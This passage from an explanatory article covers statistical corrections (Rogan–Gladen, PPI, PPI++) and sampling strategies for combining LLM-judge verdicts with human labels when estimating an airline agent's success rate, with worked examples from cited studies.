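| Rogan–Gladen | ±96 | ±18.5 |
| PPI, weight of 1 | ±10.2 | ±10.1 |
| PPI++, best weight | ±9.7 | ±8.6 |

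With either judge, the airline would do better to ignore the verdicts than to use Rogan–Gladen or unweighted PPI. Under these conditions, the variance of Rogan–Gladen is (1 − r²) / r² times that of human labels alone, so Rogan–Gladen helps only when r² is above 0.5. For an agent that succeeds half the time, this requires sensitivity and specificity of about 0.85 each. Lee and colleagues checked seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers, and none met this threshold. GPT-4.1-mini passed it on AlpacaEval, another set of chat comparisons.

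Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, suggests a rule of thumb, based on simulations, that a judge is worth using when r² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use when it is below 0.2. The small judge is far below the lower limit and Sol is barely above it. But Sol's 22% saving is uncertain, because Im's 95% interval for Sol's agreement with the human labels runs from 65% to 82%. That corresponds to a saving of roughly 8% to 40% if false passes and false fails stay balanced.

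The Claude judge in *MM-ToolSandBox*, which had completion criteria and a list of database changes, would save more human labels. Its false passes and false fails give an r² of about 0.53, so even a judge with fairly high agreement replaces only about half of the human labels in this calculation.

Both corrections treat the human labels as the truth. If raters wrongly label a random 15% of conversations and the agent really succeeds in 90%, they will pass about 0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 15% = 78%. With more data, PPI's estimate will then approach 78% instead of 90%. Raters also shouldn't see the judge's verdict before they label a conversation. The labelling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed the verdict, which the researchers acknowledge may have pulled people towards agreeing with it. This would make the judge look more accurate than it is.

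### Reusing labels for a new agent

An airline that releases a new agent every month would like to reuse its old human labels. It can do this with Rogan–Gladen if the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. With PPI, the average difference between human and judge verdicts must stay the same, and that difference also depends on how often the agent succeeds.

Suppose the old labels come from an agent with a 56.8% success rate, and the new agent succeeds 90% of the time. A judge with Sol's error rates passes 72% of the new agent's conversations. On the old sample, people and the judge had almost identical pass rates, so unweighted PPI barely changes the judge's figure and also gives 72%. PPI++ with the weight of 0.46 is further off, at 64%, because it starts from the human pass rate for the old agent. Rogan–Gladen gives the correct 90%.

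Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations and consider the assumption of constant error rates realistic, since the judge and its prompt don't change. But the conversations do change, and a better agent's remaining failures may be harder to spot, which would lower the judge's specificity. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes data in which GPT-4o-mini compared Claude Opus 4 with three other models. The Rogan–Gladen divisor ranged from 0.14 to 0.43 depending on the opponent, although each figure came from fewer than 50 labels, so part of the range is due to chance.

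*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) likewise says that Rogan–Gladen can reuse human labels across models only under the assumption that the judge behaves the same way with each model. Collecting new labels for every agent is safer, and with those labels PPI++ is more precise than Rogan–Gladen.

Lee and colleagues also show that it is sometimes better to split labels unevenly between successes and failures. For a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 that passes half the conversations, their approximation suggests about 1.7 labelled failures for every labelled success, because the judge's errors on failures add more uncertainty than its errors on successes. An airline can't know which conversations are failures until someone reads them, so this is mainly useful for choosing from existing labels.

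### Dividing a budget

Verdicts are cheap but not free, and the previous calculations assumed an unlimited number. If the judge assesses N conversations and people read a random n of them, PPI++ with the best weight has a variance of approximately

Var(h) × [(1 − r²) / n + r² / N]

The human labels reduce the first term and the verdicts reduce the second. For a fixed budget, the best ratio is

n / N = √[(1 − r²) / r² × cost of a verdict / cost of a human label]

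The better the judge, the more verdicts the airline should buy for each human label. This ratio changes only with the square root of the relative price, so if verdicts become 100 times cheaper, the airline should buy only 10 times as many per human label.

The table divides $1,000 using the earlier prices of $6.67 for a human reading, about 3 cents for a verdict from Sol, and about 0.3 cents for one from GPT-4.1-mini. The last row assumes that a judge as good as the Claude one also costs 3 cents per verdict.

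| Judge | r² | Conversations judged | Conversations people read | Equivalent number of human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 150 | 150 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.01 | 710 | 150 | 151 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.22 | 1,150 | 145 | 179 |
| As good as Claude in *MM-ToolSandBox* | 0.53 | 2,240 | 140 | 276 |

In each case, the airline spends more than 90% of the budget on human labels. Using the small judge adds as much information as one extra human label, while using the best of the three judges nearly doubles the information for the same money. The airline doesn't know r² in advance, but it can estimate r² from a small first batch of labels and adjust how it splits the budget.

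These numbers hold only if the conversations are independent. Im's conversations came from only 90 tasks, and repeated runs of one task tend to succeed or fail together. Judging more runs of the same tasks therefore adds less information than judging runs of new tasks.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) derives a similar square-root rule and a simple budget check, which is that the labels' share of the uncertainty should equal their share of the spending. In its experiment, GPT-4.1-nano judged answers to 1,000 prompts, and GPT-5, at about 16 times the price, stood in for a human rater and labelled 50 of them. The labels accounted for about 44% of the cost but 90% of the uncertainty, so by this check the researchers should have bought more. They kept to 50 because this already ranked the systems correctly 94% of the time, at a fourteenth of the cost of labelling everything. Finding out which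 agent is better may therefore take fewer labels than estimating a success rate accurately.

### Choosing which conversations people read

A random sample is the simplest choice, but it uses many labels on conversations that the judge gets right. In stratified sampling, the airline divides conversations into groups, such as cancellations and baggage questions, and samples from each. The statistician Jerzy Neyman showed that the number of labels in each group should be proportional to the group's size times its standard deviation.

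For unweighted PPI, the relevant standard deviation is that of the difference between people and the judge. Suppose cancellations make up 20% of conversations and the judge wrongly passes 30% of them, while it wrongly passes 3% of everything else. The standard deviations are √(0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 0.46 and √(0.03 × 0.97) ≈ 0.17. Cancellations should get

(0.2 × 0.46) / (0.2 × 0.46 + 0.8 × 0.17) ≈ 40%

of the labels, twice their share of the traffic. A hundred labels allocated this way are as informative as about 148 chosen at random.

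The airline has to guess these standard deviations before people have labelled anything. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Merad, Martinon and Raki, 2026) describes GLIDE, a software library that allocates more labels to groups where the judge's verdicts vary more. This variation is a reasonable substitute for the unknown standard deviations when the judge fails some conversations in every group. But if the judge passes every cancellation, including the forbidden ones, its verdicts for that group don't vary, so this method could assign very few labels to the group where they are most needed. Labelling a small batch from every group first would reveal the problem.

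Active sampling sets the chance of human review separately for each conversation. The airline might give a conversation a 50% chance if the judge's confidence is low and 5% if it is high. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) sets these chances so that the evaluator buys an expensive label only when it is worth its price, and updates them as labels arrive. A judge can give a wrong verdict with high confidence, as Mohammadi's did about the invented subscription, so every conversation should keep some chance of review.

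When some conversations are more likely to be reviewed than others, the analysis has to weight the reviewed conversations to correct for the difference. Suppose people read all 200 conversations with a large refund and one in 50 of the other 9,800. They find 20 failures among the large-refund conversations and 4 among the 196 others. Each of those 4 represents 50 conversations, so the estimate is 20 + 4 × 50 = 220 failures, or 2.2% of all 10,000 conversations. Dividing the 24 failures by the 396 conversations read would give 6.1%.

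Unell and colleagues developed Metric Match, a method for choosing which items people label. It estimates how well the judge agrees with people, rather than the agent's success rate. They accept some bias because an unbiased estimate from very few labels can be too noisy to use. On a set of medical texts, they calculate that Metric Match saves $1,041.67 in expert time compared with random selection.

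### Sending difficult cases to people

Human review can also prevent harm or correct individual verdicts. The obvious conversations to review are high-stakes ones, such as those involving an irreversible action, and ones where two automatic evaluators disagree.

The airline should use the tool log, not the judge, to find high-stakes actions. A program can list every cancellation and refund with little effort, and an agent's polite closing message doesn't affect the list. In the voice-agent study by Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, trained raters and LLM judges differed most on whether agents had obtained consent before irreversible actions, so these are also cases where a judge's verdict is most likely to differ from a human's.

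Having people review the conversations on which two evaluators disagree catches some errors but not all. In Im's study, the small judge and the boundary evaluator disagreed on 21.8% of conversations, and people reviewing these would have seen all 11 forbidden writes in the labelled sample. But the boundary evaluator can't detect an expected write with the wrong content, and the judge passes nearly everything, so the two would agree on most conversations with this error and nobody would review them.

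Im also suggests a way to limit human review after each update to an agent. The company reruns its test conversations, recomputes the boundary evaluator's labels and has people review only the conversations whose label changed. This would reveal a forbidden cancellation in a test that the agent used to handle correctly. But people would not review a conversation in which the agent refunded the wrong booking both before and after the update, because its label would stay the same.

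The most common shortcut is to have people read only the conversations that the judge fails. At the error rates in Im's study, the small judge would fail 51 of every 1,000 conversations, and reviewers would confirm 33 of these as real failures. They could report that about 65% of the judge's fail verdicts are correct. But they would miss the other 399 failures, which the judge passed, and would see no sign of them in their results.

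Reading a random 50 of the passed conversations would reveal about 21 failures, but rare failures require a larger sample. If reviewers read 300 passed conversations and find no failures, the true failure rate among passes could be as high as 1% (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). For an airline whose judge passes 10,000 conversations a month, that would mean up to 100 undetected failures a month. The airline therefore needs to review a random sample of passes as well as the flagged conversations, and it should keep the two sets of results separate or weight them correctly.

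### Tests with real judges

Merad and colleagues tested GLIDE on R-Judge, a set of 568 conversations between users and AI assistants in areas such as finance, programming and smart-home devices. Experts had marked the assistant's behaviour as a security risk in 52.5% of the conversations, while an LLM judge flagged 65.5%. The researchers hid all but 100 of the expert labels and estimated the risk rate in several ways. They repeated this 1,000 times, keeping a different set of labels each time.

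Intervals based only on the judge's verdicts contained the true rate far less often than they should have. Intervals from PPI++ were about as reliable as those from human labels alone, both with a random sample and with a sample stratified by area. Active sampling based on the judge's stated confidence also gave reliable intervals. The correlation between the judge and the experts was about 0.59, so by the formula above, the 100 labels and the remaining 468 verdicts should give about the same precision as 140 labels alone. This is a useful gain from a judge with a bias of 13 points, though the test covers one judge and a fairly balanced set of conversations. If failures occurred in only 2% of an airline's conversations, a random sample of 100 would contain about two.

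Chen and colleagues used votes from Chatbot Arena on Claude Opus 4 and three rival models. They kept 10% of the votes, 41 to 49 per pair of models, as human labels and had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judge the rest. The raw verdicts were sometimes so biased that 90% intervals computed from them never contained the true win rate. The PPI++ intervals averaged 27 to 30 points wide, compared with 35 to 44 for unweighted PPI and 76 to 96 for Rogan–Gladen.

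Chen and colleagues rightly conclude that PPI++ is the better correction, but they don't compare it with human labels alone. By the usual formula, 41 to 49 votes would give intervals about 24 to 26 points wide, slightly narrower than those from PPI++. With judges this weak, the theoretical gain is small, and estimating the best weight from so few labels probably cancelled it. To address this, Arawjo shrinks the weight when there are too few labels to estimate it well, and sets a minimum of 15 human labels. Merad and colleagues recommend about 50 labels for the standard intervals and a resampling method for fewer.

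Corrections matter even more when comparing agents. In the earlier example, agent A succeeded in 50% of conversations and agent B in 45%, but the judge scored them at 55% and about 59%. With 10,000 verdicts for each agent, a standard significance test on the raw verdicts would show B ahead by more than five standard errors. Collecting more verdicts would make this wrong conclusion look more certain.

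Arawjo demonstrates the same danger with a real judge that had "substantial agreement" with people. The raw verdicts produced a highly significant difference that did not exist, even with several judges, separate validation data and two human raters. In his simulations with numerical scores, the risk of false findings was highest when agreement was almost perfect. He therefore advises never running significance tests on raw verdicts and provides versions of nine common tests that use human labels to correct for the judge's bias.

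Checking an agent every week adds another source of false alarms. If each weekly test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93%. GLIDE includes a method that keeps the total chance of a false alarm below a chosen limit however many times the company tests the agent. The method updates a running estimate with a few human labels from each batch, and a good judge helps it detect a decline sooner.

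### Human review in two retail systems

*Operationalising Multi-Dimensional Evaluation for Conversational Agents* (Kumar M, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that Lowe's, an American home-improvement chain, uses to evaluate its chatbots. An LLM judge assesses about 50,000 records a day for qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness, and sorts them by topic. To validate the system, four trained annotators labelled 12,980 records without knowing which model had judged them. The sample was stratified so that rare topics were well represented.

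The best judge had an average F1 score of 0.93 for sorting records by topic and by what customers wanted, and people accepted 89% of the translations. But Kumar M and colleagues report no comparable figure for helpfulness or truthfulness, so the large human sample gives little evidence of whether the judge can recognise a bad answer. Each record also had only one annotator, so there is no measure of how far people agree.

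The system automatically re-evaluates a record only when the judge's output is incomplete or in the wrong format, so a well-formatted but wrong verdict goes through. Kumar M and colleagues recommend sending low-confidence, safety-critical and high-impact cases to people, but don't report how many they send or what reviewers find. If the annotators had given each of the 12,980 records a pass or fail for truthfulness, those labels alone would have been enough to estimate the overall pass rate to within about one percentage point, though reweighting the topics would lose some precision. With that many labels, an LLM judge is more useful for breaking results down by topic or day than for estimating the overall rate.

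eBay's system for its shopping assistant makes more use of human labels for individual errors. Singh, Bhadouria and colleagues (2026), in *Structured & Tiered Agentic Response Evaluation (STARe)*, divide the judging into stages. The judge first looks for serious errors, such as invented facts or a breach of policy, and any of these makes the answer "Bad". It then checks whether the answer contains what this kind of request needs, and finally marks down otherwise excellent answers for problems such as poor structure.

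People labelled about 1,000 answers to develop and test the judge. Four people and the judge were then compared on 500 answers, chosen to include extra examples of rare errors such as invented facts and policy breaches. This lets people test the judge on those errors without reading thousands of good answers, but the error rate in the sample is not the rate in real traffic.

Singh and colleagues report Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, first for the four people and then with the judge added as a fifth rater. On policy and safety, adding the judge lowered kappa from 0.96 to 0.86. This drop understates how much less the judge agreed with people than they agreed with each other, because six of the ten pairs among five raters are still pairs of people. If kappa is roughly an average over pairs, the judge's agreement with a person was about (10 × 0.86 − 6 × 0.96) / 4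 = 0.71. For structure and clarity, the same calculation gives 0.56, compared with 0.96 among people. Kappa for whether the answer contained what the user needed was 0.61 with or without the judge.

The eBay team also compared the judge's verdicts with users' feedback. The judge flagged 1.63 times as many errors in conversations with negative feedback as in those with positive feedback. This suggests that it detects problems users notice, although the comparison covers a limited subset of conversations.

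Neither company describes using its human labels to correct the judge's overall figures. eBay could do so with the labels it already has if its test answers resemble real traffic and it knows how heavily it oversampled each kind of error. Lowe's would first need human labels for the qualities it wants to measure.
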